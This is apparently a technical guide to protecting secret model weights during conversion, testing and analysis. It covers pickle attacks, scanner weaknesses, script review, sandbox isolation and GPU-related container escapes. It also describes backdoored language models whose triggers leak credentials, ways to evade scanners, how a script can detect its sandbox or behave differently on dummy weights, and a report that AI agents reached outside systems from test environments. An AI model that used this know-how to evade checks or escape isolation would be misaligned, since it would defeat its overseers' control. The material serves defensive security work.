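The container largely protected Hugging Face's own systems, because it ran on a platform designed for strangers' code, but it did not protect the token, which was inside it. A company that converts outside models can avoid exposing its credentials this way by splitting the work into two jobs. The first job, which has no credentials or network connection, opens the pickle file and writes a safetensors file. The second, which has permission to save to the company's store, takes the safetensors file and never opens the pickle file. The company should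 also discard the first job's machine after each file, so that code hidden in one model can't alter the next. Code that alters its own model gains the attacker little, because the supplier of a malicious model could have put bad weights in it anyway.

### Code that comes with the model

A safetensors file doesn't describe the model's architecture, so the program that loads it has to get that from somewhere else. For well-known designs, the code is already part of the user's toolkit. For newer ones, the model's repository often includes Python files, and loading the model runs them with the same rights as any other program. The safetensors format doesn't prevent this, because the code is in separate files.

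PyTorch's torch.hub.load function downloads a model together with its code. Until version 2.10, it gave a warning and then ran the code. PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* release notes say that the function now asks for confirmation by default before it runs code from a repository that isn't on the trusted list. This helps a user who is present and reads the question. Nobody is there to answer during an overnight job, so its author will probably have set the option that skips the question.

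A server that lets users choose a model can also end up running hidden code. HiddenLayer reported a case in ChromaDB, a database program for AI applications. Anyone who could reach a ChromaDB server over the network could send it a reference to a malicious Hugging Face model. The server loaded the model before checking whether the sender had permission, so an attacker could take full control of the server process.

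Some attacks work only if the victim runs a script as well as loading the model. Casey and colleagues hid commands in the descriptive notes of files in ONNX, a format for moving models between toolkits. The commands ran when a separate script read the notes and executed them, not when the model was loaded. An attacker could supply that script too and tell users the model won't work without it.

A company with secret weights should treat a repository's Python files as unreviewed scripts. It can often avoid them by taking only the safetensors file and having an engineer write the architecture code or copy it from a trusted toolkit.

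### Bugs in the programs that read safe formats

GGUF, which appeared in August 2023, is a format designed for loading and running models quickly, especially language models. Qin and colleagues group it with safetensors as a format that holds data rather than instructions. But a program still has to read the file, and an attacker may be able to exploit a bug in that program.

Suppose that a file declares how many numbers a table contains, and the reader multiplies this by 8 bytes to decide how much memory to reserve. A 64-bit counter starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the file declares 2⁶¹ + 1 numbers, then

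8 × (2⁶¹ + 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 8

and the counter shows 8. The reader reserves 8 bytes, starts copying a far longer table into them, and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. With carefully chosen data, an attacker can sometimes turn this into running code. A careful programmer checks for the overflow before reserving any memory. PyTorch's 2026 flaw, in which the reader trusted a declared size that didn't match the data, came from a similar oversight.

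These bugs are a much smaller problem than pickle, because an attacker has to find a mistake in a particular reader, and an update removes it. An attack through pickle only uses features that work as designed. Still, a machine that opens strangers' GGUF or safetensors files needs regular updates, and there is no good reason to give it access to secret weights.

### How common are pickle files now?

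Three counts of models on Hugging Face give very different figures, partly because they measured different things.

| Models counted | Result |
|---|---|
| 22,834 model files in the most downloaded repositories, March 2024 | 59% in formats that Casey and colleagues call unsafe |
| 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, March 2025 | 44.9% contain pickle files |
| 10,023 repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026, with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | 9.3% contain pickle files |

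The 2024 figure is based on a broad definition of "unsafe" that includes ONNX and NumPy, a format for tables of numbers. Counting only PyTorch's default format, plain pickle, and the closely related Joblib format lowers it to 38 percent.

The drop from 44.9 to 9.3 percent shows that most new models now avoid pickle, but it doesn't mean that four-fifths of the old files have disappeared. Qin and colleagues looked only at repositories less than a year old, while Kellas and colleagues included older ones, many of which remain popular. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files, and downloads of pickle models were still rising. Many repositories also keep the pickle file after adding a safetensors copy, so a carelessly written script may still open the pickle file.

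Well-known organizations also publish new pickle files. Qin and colleagues found them in recent repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Nothing suggests that these are malicious, but they get users into the habit of loading pickle files.

A company could require pickle files to go through the two-job conversion before they reach research machines. Based on the 2026 figure, this rule would affect only about one in eleven of the popular new repositories. The company would probably have to convert fewer than that, because many repositories with pickle files also offer a safetensors copy.

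## What can be checked before a file or script is run?

Before a company opens an outside model or runs a new conversion script, it can ask where the file came from, what it can do, and whether it does what its author claims. Each question needs different evidence. A signature can show who published a file, and reading a script can show what it could access on the machine. Neither proves that the script rounds the weights correctly or that a model has no hidden behaviour.

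### Hashes and signatures

A checksum must be a cryptographic hash to detect deliberate tampering. Simpler checksums such as CRC-32 are designed to catch accidental damage, and someone who alters a checkpoint can change a few more bytes to restore the original checksum. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number.

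A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, so it matters where the hash came from. If a researcher gets a model and its hash from the same web page, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. Signatures address this:

1. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. The publisher computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature.
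3. The researcher computes the hash of her own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature fits it.

An attacker can't make a valid signature for an altered file without the private key. The researcher still has to get the right public key from a source the attacker doesn't control, and anyone who steals the private key can sign any file.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Provenance is the record of where a file came from and who has changed it. They argue that testing can establish only how a model behaves, not which model a company has. If a model has no signature, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

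They also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards while leaving its performance intact. The original developer's signature doesn't cover these altered copies. For its own conversions, a company can sign a record that lists the hashes of the input, the script and the output. Anyone can then trace a converted model back to its original checkpoint, though the record doesn't show that the script did only the intended conversion.

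### How scanners judge a pickle file

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without carrying them out and lists the functions that the file would import. Hugging Face does this for every pickle file that users upload, shows the list beside the file and highlights suspicious entries. It also runs an ordinary antivirus program, which doesn't detect pickle attacks. The company warns that its scan isn't foolproof. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) cites a report that Hugging Face still lets anyone download files that fail the scan.

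Some scanners use a blocklist of dangerous functions and let everything else through. Others use an allowlist of harmless functions and flag everything else. An incomplete blocklist misses attacks, while an incomplete allowlist produces false alarms.

Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that blocklists can't work well because a complete one would have to cover virtually every Python library. The company tested this by uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners didn't flag it. It built an allowlist for its own scanner, Fickling, from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. Most of the files used the same few functions. A function qualified for the list only if it couldn't run code, read or change parts of other objects, fetch further functions, or load another pickle.

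Trail of Bits then tested Fickling on clean files from Hugging Face and on malicious versions made by injecting attack code into them. Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99 percent of the clean ones. But Fickling's makers designed the test, and the clean files came from the same site as the files used to build the allowlist.

### What other researchers measured

Three studies from 2026 reported much worse results. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun built 3,000 malicious files to evade scanners and compared them with 3,000 popular harmless files. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues used synthetic files in 135 groups, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. Qin and colleagues focused on false alarms, using 706 harmless files from real repositories.

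| Test | Scanner | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and colleagues | PickleScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| | ModelScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| | Fickling | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
| Lan and colleagues | ModelScan | 22 of 70; no verdict on 48 | 0 of 65; no verdict on 20 |
| | ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| | Fickling | 60 of 70; no verdict on 10 | 50 of 65; no verdict on 15 |
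| Qin and colleagues | PickleScan | Too few tested to compare | 25.4% of those it could scan |
| | Fickling | Too few tested to compare | 99.6% of those it could scan |

Fickling's false-alarm rate was 99.6 percent in one test, but Trail of Bits reported 1 percent, probably because the two tests used different settings. Qin and colleagues explain that the default allowlist permits only a few functions built into Python, such as the one that creates a set. Trail of Bits tested a longer list made for machine-learning files. A company should test the exact version and settings it plans to use, on the kinds of files its researchers download.

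Lan and colleagues' harmless files also included many that call custom functions while loading. Fickling and ModelAudit flag files that can do this, even harmless ones, and a cautious company might want the warning.

False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. Casey and colleagues found that about one in a thousand files on Hugging Face was malicious. At that rate, 10,000 files would include about ten malicious ones. A scanner that caught all ten but also flagged a quarter of the harmless files would raise about 2,500 false alarms, so about one in 250 flagged files would be malicious. People who see that many false alarms soon start ignoring the warnings.

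### Why scanners miss malicious files

Scanners can miss pickle instructions by looking in the wrong place, because toolkits can pack them inside archives or compressed files. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 22 ways that five toolkits load pickle data, and existing scanners overlooked 19 of them.

A malformed file can crash a scanner partway through a check and still load. Liu and colleagues found nine ways to cause this, seven of which defeated every scanner they tested. In Lan and colleagues' test, ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of 135 groups, though all of those verdicts were correct. Software should treat a missing verdict as a failed check, because treating "no alarm" as "safe" would have let through the 48 malicious groups that ModelScan did not judge.

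A function that has a harmless-looking name and isn't on any blocklist may call one that is. Liu and colleagues found 133 such functions, and the best scanner missed 89 percent of them.

**Bugs in the scanner.** Fickling runs several checks in sequence. According to *CVE-2026-14535* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an earlier check marked every function as already reported, so the allowlist check skipped them all. Files that used Python standard library functions missing from Fickling's blocklist could then pass as "likely safe", and Fickling's own loading function would open them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14535* lists versions up to 0.1.11 as affected.

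Trail of Bits had promoted the allowlist as an alternative to a blocklist, but Fickling still used a blocklist in February 2026. After somebody reported another way past Fickling's checks that month, OSV's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3* (2026) described the analysis as working as intended, and a few modules were added to the blocklist.

### Judging how a file uses a function

Many false alarms come from judging a function by its name alone. Some image-recognition model files use getattr, a function that reads part of an object, to rebuild the model, but attackers can use it too. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found no malicious behaviour.

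The DITTO scanner tracks what happens to each function after a file fetches it. It works through the file's pickle instructions, but records what each risky step would do instead of running it. It then discards the routine steps and uses a language model to judge from the rest whether the file is only rebuilding a model. For one malicious file, this filtering left two of 258 recorded steps, which showed the file fetching a function that runs text as code and passing it the attacker's text.

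In a test by Qin and colleagues, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7 percent of 959 harmless ones. In the example of 10,000 files, that false alarm rate would produce about 70 false alarms, and one in eight flagged files would be malicious. However, Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the test collection, and an attacker could try to mislead the language model by planting text in the file.

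The alternative is to have a person decide. Kellas and colleagues did this for a popular flair model that Hugging Face's scanner had marked as suspicious. They read the model's instructions and then flair's source code to confirm that the instructions were normal. They considered this too much work for every user to repeat with every model.

A company can also rebuild every file, whether or not it looks suspicious, as Gilkarov and Dubin propose. Their loader runs only approved function calls, keeps the harmless parts and saves them as a clean pickle or safetensors file. They report that this disarmed every attack in their tests. Like the two-job conversion, this method removes the code from the file but doesn't show whether the weights are sound.

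### Reviewing a conversion script

Scripts need a different kind of check because they are supposed to run code. Suppose an engineer submits this script to make the 4-bit copy on Tuesday. The package "shrinkbits" is invented.

```
1  import os, subprocess, requests, torch
2  from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
3  subprocess.run("pip install shrinkbits", shell=True)
4  from shrinkbits import to_4bit
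5  model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("/store/monday", trust_remote_code=True)
6  scales = torch.load("/store/scales.pt", weights_only=False)
7  torch.save(to_4bit(model, scales), "/shared/monday-4bit.pt")
8  requests.post(os.environ["STATUS_URL"], json=dict(os.environ))
```

It is short and would probably work. A reviewer should still send it back.

| Check | What the reviewer finds | What to change |
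|---|---|---|
| Loading | Line 6 turns off restricted mode, so code hidden in scales.pt would run | Store the scales in safetensors |
| Bundled code | Line 5 allows Python files stored beside the checkpoint to run | Turn the option off and use reviewed architecture code |
| Subprocesses | Line 3 starts another program from inside the script | Install packages before the job starts |
| Network calls | Lines 3 and 8 contact other servers | Remove both and let the job system report completion |
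| Credentials | Line 8 sends all of the program's environment settings, which often include keys | Send none of them |
| Output | Line 7 saves a working model, in pickle, to a folder open to the whole company | Write safetensors to the guarded store |
| Dependencies | Line 3 doesn't say which version of shrinkbits to install | Pin the exact version and its hash |

None of this proves bad intent. The author may have added line 8 for debugging and line 3 because the package was missing on her machine. The reviewer doesn't need to determine her intent, because the script needs the same changes either way.

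#### Harm in a dependency

After the changes, the script is only a few lines long, and nearly all the work happens inside to_4bit. That function may be thousands of lines long and use other packages. Pinning ensures that the job uses the version the reviewer saw, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has read its code.

Pradhan and colleagues showed that a dependency can also undermine other protections. In one of their attacks, the victim installs a package that replaces a standard Python component with an altered version. The model file then loads that component by its usual, approved name. PyTorch's restricted mode stopped only 39 of 1,000 such files, but it stopped all 2,000 files in the other two attacks. The attack works only if the victim installs the package, but users often install the packages listed in a model's instructions. The reviewer therefore has to examine the whole list of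 packages on the machine as well as the script.

#### Harm that looks like rounding

Suppose the weights in one block range from −0.15 to 0.15. Sixteen evenly spaced levels are then 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.043 lies between the levels 0.03 and 0.05. Ordinary rounding picks 0.05, which is off by 0.007. A tampered script could pick 0.03, which is off by 0.013. Both errors are smaller than one step, so a test for large changes would miss the difference. An attacker could make up to 500 billion such choices across the model and use them to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

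Some legitimate quantization methods round certain weights to the farther of the two nearest levels because this keeps the layer's output closer to the original. A line that adds a "rounding correction" from scales.pt could belong to such a method. If the harm comes from the correction numbers in that file, a reviewer could read every line of code and find nothing wrong.

The company could require plain rounding to the nearest level, which leaves no choices to abuse, though the small model may be slightly less accurate. If it wants the more accurate method, it should use a reviewed program to calculate the corrections from the original weights instead of accepting a file of corrections from the author.

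### Running exactly what the reviewer approved

The approval is useful only if the script can't change afterwards. The signatures used for model files work here too:

1. The author submits the script, its settings and the list of pinned packages. The system computes one hash for the whole bundle.
2. Someone who didn't write the script reviews the bundle and approves that hash.
3. A signing service signs the hash. Neither the author nor the reviewer has its key.
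4. The conversion service makes its own copy of the bundle, recomputes the hash, checks the signature and runs that copy.

If the service checked the files in a shared folder and then ran them from there, somebody could swap them after the check. The bundle has to include the settings because changing the output folder can make an approved script put the model in the wrong place. The script also must not download code while it runs, which line 3 currently does, because the signature would cover the download command but not the downloaded code.

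Pinned packages do not receive security fixes automatically, so the company has to withdraw a bundle's approval when someone discovers a flaw in one of its packages, then review the updated bundle.

### When AI agents write the scripts

AI agents can write scripts much faster than people can read them. Suppose that ten engineers each use an agent that writes five 100-line scripts a day, and that a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Reading every script would take 25 hours of work a day, more than three full-time reviewers could do. Reviewers would probably approve scripts they had only skimmed.

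Automated checks can do some of this work. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) tested a code scanner on servers that connect AI models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. One person reviewed a sample of 294 warnings and judged 56 percent of them correct. For problems with a simple pattern, such as an unpinned package version, the share was 79 to 93 percent. It was 17 to 24 percent where the harm depended on how the program later used a value, such as whether a piece of text ended up in a system command.

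If conversion scripts are similar, a scanner could reliably catch the unpinned package in line 3, and probably the two risky settings in lines 5 and 6, because they are fixed pieces of text. It would be much less reliable at telling whether a rounding correction is genuine. A language model might do better, as DITTO did with pickle files, but DITTO's model had to judge only a few extracted steps, not a program and its dependencies.

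This evidence supports using automated checks to reject scripts before a person reviews them, but it is too weak to justify letting a tool approve a script that will read secret weights. A company can save more reviewing time by having fewer scripts to review. If it maintains one reviewed converter, most agents need to write only a short settings file, which a person can check in a minute.

### A backdoor in the numbers

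A backdoor is hidden model behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to put one into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba. When the altered model was used in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to hand over the project's credentials. The researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice", Help Net Security reports. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a different backdoor, in the built-in memory that some newer models use, by changing about 0.02 percent of the model's parameters.

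A pickle scanner can't find such a backdoor, because the backdoor can work without suspicious instructions in the file. Lan and colleagues say that scans of this kind can't rule one out.

Testing is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If the trigger is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possibilities. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. Testers can do better by guessing likely triggers, but a model that passes those tests could still have a trigger they didn't guess.

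A valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs note that developers of public models usually don't disclose their training data and that users have no guarantee of the integrity of the training process. A company knows more about its own models if it keeps signed records of the data, code and checkpoints from each stage of training. If someone later finds a backdoor, those records can help the company work out which stage introduced it and which other checkpoints may contain it.

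## How is an unreviewed script isolated while it runs?

Reviewers and scanners will miss some harmful scripts, so a company also has to use a sandbox to limit what a script can do while it runs. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the script shares with the host (the machine it runs on). This matters because a script can attack whatever it shares.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

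To open a file or send data over a network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has access to everything on the machine, so a script that exploits a kernel bug can read every file there, including checkpoints that other jobs are using.

A container gives a script its own view of the machine's files, programs and network, but the host's kernel still carries out the script's system calls. A bug in that kernel, or in the software that runs containers, can let the script escape. Google Cloud's documentation for *GKE Sandbox*, a service that isolates containers, notes that container software often has special privileges on the host.

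A company can add a filter that blocks the system calls a script doesn't need. The filter has to suit the script, and some programs need very broad calls such as ioctl, which controls devices. The host's kernel also enforces the filter, so gVisor, an open-source sandbox project, warns that a filtered program is still "only one system call away from host compromise".

gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles the script's system calls itself. If a script asks for its own process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in a table of its own, and the host's kernel never receives the request. When gVisor needs something from the host, it makes one of a small set of permitted calls instead of passing on the script's call. According to its developers, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels to get out, and the two share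 no code. The drawback is that a script can't use any Linux feature that they haven't rebuilt.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own Linux kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. A script inside it still shares the physical machine and the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines. A script on a separate physical machine shares only the networks and storage that the company connects to that machine.

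| Isolation | What the script shares with the host | What an attacker has to exploit | Google Cloud's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel, with most system calls available | The kernel or the container software | None given |
| Container with a filter | The kernel, with fewer system calls available | A system call that the filter allows | None given |
| gVisor | A few system calls, which only gVisor makes | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | Starts in under 0.2 seconds |
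| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor or the hardware | Starts in 1 to 2 seconds; uses 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core |
| Separate machine | Connected networks and storage | A service on the network or in the storage system | None given |

Tuesday's quantization script needs at least 17 minutes to read the checkpoint, so two extra seconds at the start don't matter, and a small virtual machine is a sensible choice for it. The host should run no other jobs, because neither gVisor nor a virtual machine stops side-channel attacks, in which a program works out another program's data from clues such as the timing of a processor they share.

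A strong sandbox can still leak a model if its settings are wrong. By default, gVisor's quick command for trying out the software lets a script read the host's entire file system. The script can't change those files, but read access is enough to steal a model. On Google's service, a script in gVisor can't reach the host's metadata, which includes details of the project and machine. A small virtual machine gives the script its own kernel, but the script can still reach the metadata unless the company blocks the address.

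Google Cloud also warns that storage drivers, the programs that connect a sandbox to its files, run outside the sandbox and may have wide access to the host. Every job that reads a checkpoint depends on a storage driver, so the company should give the driver as few rights as possible.

### Why GPU access weakens isolation

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). A script that uses a GPU has to communicate with the GPU's driver, which runs as part of the host's kernel. This gives the script a way to reach the kernel, which gVisor otherwise keeps it away from.

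gVisor's *GPU Support* explains how this works with NVIDIA's chips. The script sends the driver a request through ioctl. gVisor copies the request, makes small changes where it has to, and forwards it to the driver on the host. It forwards only requests on an approved list, which its developers drew up by running many GPU programs. If a bug in the driver can be triggered only by a request that isn't on the list, the script can't reach it. But gVisor gives little protection against bugs in the requests it does forward, and it doesn't check the areas of memory that the script asks the GPU to use. The developers call prompt driver updates imperative, with or without gVisor.

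Google's small virtual machines don't support GPUs, although other systems can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine. Google Cloud advises against time-sharing a GPU between sandboxed jobs, because the chip doesn't fully isolate them from one another. A job that reads secret weights should therefore not share its GPUs with other jobs.

#### A flaw in the software that connects containers to GPUs

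Researchers at the security company Wiz investigated whether customers of an AI service who share a GPU could see each other's models. They found an easier target in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the standard software for giving containers access to GPUs.

The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, let an attacker escape the container by supplying a malicious image, the package of files and software that a container starts from. The image could make the toolkit attach the host's whole file system to the container. That access was read-only, which would have been enough to steal any unencrypted weights stored there. The attacker could also gain full control of the machine, because the host's container software takes commands through special files called sockets, and Linux lets a program write to a socket even if its folder is read-only.

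Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024 and withheld the details of the exploit. NVIDIA released a fix, version 1.16.2, on 26 September. The flaw did not affect containers that used the Container Device Interface, another way of connecting them to GPUs.

Another critical flaw in the toolkit became public in July 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates its severity 9.0 out of 10 and locates it in the steps that prepare a container before it starts. An attacker could use the flaw to run code with elevated permissions.

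Both flaws were in the software that sets up a container, so a sandbox that only restricts the running script might not have stopped attacks that used them. gVisor's developers say it can't help against attacks on the software that launches it. Wiz concluded that companies should have at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as virtualization. A company can also build every image itself, so that someone who submits a script has no control over it.

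Some jobs don't need a GPU. Quantizing weights by simple rounding takes so little calculation that an ordinary server can do it about as fast as it can read the weights from storage. More accurate quantization methods often run the model on sample text, which requires GPUs. Simple rounding is easier to isolate because it doesn't need a GPU, which is a reason to choose it when both methods are good enough for the purpose.

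### One conversion job from start to finish

Suppose an AI agent wrote Tuesday's quantization script and nobody has finished reviewing it. The script has to turn Monday's checkpoint, 1 TB of 16-bit weights, into a 4-bit model. It works on blocks of 128 neighbouring weights and stores one 16-bit scale per block. The company should run reviewed scripts in the same sandbox as unreviewed ones, since the reviewer may have missed something.

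#### A rehearsal on random numbers

The script first runs on dummy weights. A trusted program reads the names, shapes and number types of the tables in the checkpoint and creates a file with the same layout, filled with random numbers. For a 100-layer model, a dummy file with two layers takes up about 20 GB and is enough to find most programming errors. A full-size run can then show whether the script runs out of memory or time.

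The engineer and her agent can see everything in this rehearsal, including complete error messages, and can repeat it as often as they like. The sandbox records every file the script tries to open and every connection it tries to make, so a forgotten line that sends the job's settings to another server would appear in the record. The record also shows which system calls the script needs, so the company can write a filter for it.

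A rehearsal on random numbers can't prove that a script is harmless, because a malicious script could probably tell them from trained weights and do nothing harmful until it got the real file. The rehearsal is also a poor test of the converted model's accuracy. Trained models often contain a few unusually large weights, which make rounding harder, and simple random numbers don't reproduce them.

The names and shapes of the tables in dummy weights still reveal much of the model's architecture, so the rehearsal should take place inside the company.

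#### Settings for the real run

A trusted launcher starts a new virtual machine. The launcher gets the data key from the key service, decrypts the checkpoint and attaches it to the virtual machine as a read-only drive. The script can read the weights but never has the key.

| Setting | Value for this job | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software image | One that the security team built, identified by its hash | The script can't bring or download other packages |
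| Input | Monday's checkpoint only, read-only | The script can't change the original or read other models |
| Network | None, including the metadata address | The script can't send the weights anywhere |
| Credentials | None | Code in the sandbox can't use the company's other systems |
| User | An ordinary account, not root (the administrator) | The script has fewer ways to attack the rest of the machine |
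| Time | 60 minutes | A stuck or hostile script can't run for days |
| Disk | 260 GB in a quarantine store | There is room for one converted copy but not two |
| Messages to the requester | "Finished" or "failed" | The script can't put weights in an error message |

The disk limit can be this tight because the size of the result is predictable. The 4-bit weights take up 250 GB, and the scales take up

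500 billion ÷ 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 7.8 GB

for a total of about 258 GB. Writing the result takes just over 4 minutes on top of the 17 for reading, so an hour leaves plenty of time for the calculation.

Short messages make it harder to find out why a job failed. The engineer can usually reproduce the problem on dummy weights. If she can't, someone on the security team can read the full log inside the protected system and tell her what went wrong.

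When the script stops, the launcher destroys the virtual machine and erases its temporary storage and the memory of any GPU it used. This should happen before anyone checks the result. In the attack on Hugging Face's conversion service, the untrusted model was able to switch off the size check because both ran in the same program. HiddenLayer called sandboxing "a great first step" but argued that untrusted code still shouldn't run in an application that performs an important service.

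#### Checking the converted file

A trusted program on another machine now reads the file in the quarantine store. It first checks that the file is in safetensors format, that the header lists the same tables as the original model, and that each table has the expected size. For example, a 10,000 by 10,000 table holds 100 million weights, so the converted version must have exactly 50 million bytes of 4-bit numbers and 781,250 scales.

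The program then compares the values with the original weights. With plain rounding, it can check every one. Suppose that the script spaces the 16 levels evenly between −s and s, where s is the largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign. Neighbouring levels are 2s/15 apart, and a correctly rounded weight moves by at most half that distance:

|original − converted| ≤ s/15

In the earlier example of a block from −0.15 to 0.15, the limit is 0.01, so the tampered rounding of 0.043 to 0.03 fails the check. The program must also confirm that the script stored the right value of s, because otherwise the script could shift a whole block. Reading both files takes about 21 minutes.

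If a file passes this test, its weights are what plain rounding must produce, except possibly those exactly halfway between two levels, so the script had almost no opportunity to tamper with the file. But a company that can write this checker could write the converter almost as easily, and for plain rounding it probably should. The check is more useful when the conversion is complicated but the result is easy to verify. For example, a script that rearranges the weights for a new kind of chip may be long and hard to follow, but the checker only has to confirm that each number appears unchanged in its new position.

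Methods that deliberately round some weights to the farther level are much harder to check, because the limit has to rise to a full step, which would let the tampered rounding pass. For these methods, the company has to rely on a reviewed program and on tests of the converted model.

Whichever method the script used, the checker should save the approved numbers in a new file with a new header, which removes anything the script hid in the old one. The checker is also exposed to attack because it reads an untrusted file on a machine that has the original weights. It should have no network connection and accept only one simple format.

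#### Where the new model goes

The converted file is a full copy of the model, so it never goes to the engineer who requested it. Instead, the checker moves it to the controlled store and adds it to the inventory.

She receives a message with the new copy's name, size and hash. The serving team can use the name to load the model onto its guarded servers, where she can test its speed by sending it text. If the check fails, the company keeps the log but deletes the file instead of giving it to her to debug, because a model with a few wrong tables may be almost as useful to a thief as a correct one.

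### Different settings for testing and analysis

Wednesday's tests need less access than the conversion. An unreviewed test script can run in a sandbox that contains no weights and send its questions to a trusted server that runs the model. The script can reach no other address. For a test with 10,000 questions and 1 KB of text per answer, the answers total 10 MB, and the scores take up much less.

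Coding tests need another sandbox because they check the programs a model writes by running them. Nobody has reviewed these programs either, and they don't need the weights or the other answers, so each should run in its own environment, which the company deletes after each question. gVisor's fast start helps because a test may involve thousands of short programs.

An analysis script that records every intermediate value in all 100 layers produces 2 MB per token, so a study of one million tokens would fill 2 TB, twice the size of the model. The script needs that much working storage inside the sandbox, but the researcher may need only a chart and a table of averages.

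| | Conversion | Testing | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script reads the weights | Yes | No | Often |
| GPU access for the script | Usually unnecessary | No | Usually |
| Working storage | Little beyond the result | Little | Possibly several terabytes |
| Result | A complete model | Answers and scores | Charts and summary figures |
| Destination | The controlled store | The tester | The researcher, within an output quota |

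A script with direct access to the weights could write them to its working storage and label them as intermediate values. The company should therefore treat that storage as another copy of the model and erase it after the job. The results of an analysis are also hard to check, because nobody knows beforehand what they should be. The output quota is the main protection against theft, and a person can look at the charts before releasing them.

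### Settings for a stranger's file

The settings change again when the company trusts its script but not the weight file, as with a public model from the internet.

| Setting | Unreviewed script, secret weights | Trusted script, outside file |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing to protect | The weights | The machine and its credentials |
| Secret weights in the sandbox | The one checkpoint the job needs | None |
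| Network while the job runs | None | None |
| Limit on output | Essential | Needed only to avoid filling the disk |
| Error messages | Restricted | Available to the researcher |
| Converted file | Controlled store only | Ordinary research storage, after a format check |

The researcher can have the converted file because its contents were already public. The sandbox has no network connection, so someone else has to download the original before the job starts.

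A researcher comparing a public model with Monday's checkpoint should run each in its own sandbox rather than load both in one script. She can then give them the same questions and compare the answers. If she needs to compare the weights directly, she should first convert the public model to safetensors in a separate job.

### Testing the sandbox itself

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems from test environments. This is strong evidence that a company should have its isolation tested by people who didn't build it.

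A tester can check the isolation settings by running a script that tries everything they are supposed to prevent. The script tries to open a connection, read the metadata address, list other checkpoints, change the original file, find credentials and write more than 260 GB. The tester should use dummy weights in case an attempt succeeds.

The script should also check which sandbox it is in, because a mistake in the settings could start an ordinary container instead. A script can easily identify gVisor by reading the kernel's log, which gVisor replaces with a made-up one that begins "Starting gVisor...". The company should repeat the tests whenever it updates the sandbox, the GPU driver or the launcher, since any of these changes could reopen a route out of the sandbox.

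### Weight enclaves in the SL5 Standard

The sandbox described above lets an unreviewed script read secret weights under tight restrictions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would not allow this even under such restrictions. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that worked with security staff from AI developers. It adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of controls and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

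The draft describes a company network with no connection to any outside network. This network contains weight enclaves, isolated zones that hold the most sensitive models and the systems that need direct access to them.

| | Weight enclave | Rest of the SL5 network |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, running and fine-tuning the protected models; interpretability research on their weights | Other research, including experiments that AI models write; less capable models |
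| Code | Only tested and signed programs | Unreviewed code may run in confined machines with few privileges |
| Interactive coding | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Data leaving | Through a link with a speed limit built into the hardware | Only to other company sites, over encrypted links |

In an interactive coding environment, a researcher types a few lines, looks at the result and decides what to type next. Each line is new code that nobody has tested or signed, so the ban on these environments follows from the rule about signed programs. An interpretability researcher would have to write and submit the whole experiment in advance.

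Tuesday's quantization script needs every weight, so it would have to run in the enclave and would have to be reviewed first. The agent could still write it and try it on dummy weights in a confined machine elsewhere on the network. The company would then test and sign the finished version and move it into the enclave. The converted model would also stay in the enclave. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. To move the 258 GB copy to another site, the company would probably have to carry it on an encrypted drive, because the copy would be too large to send under the speed limit.

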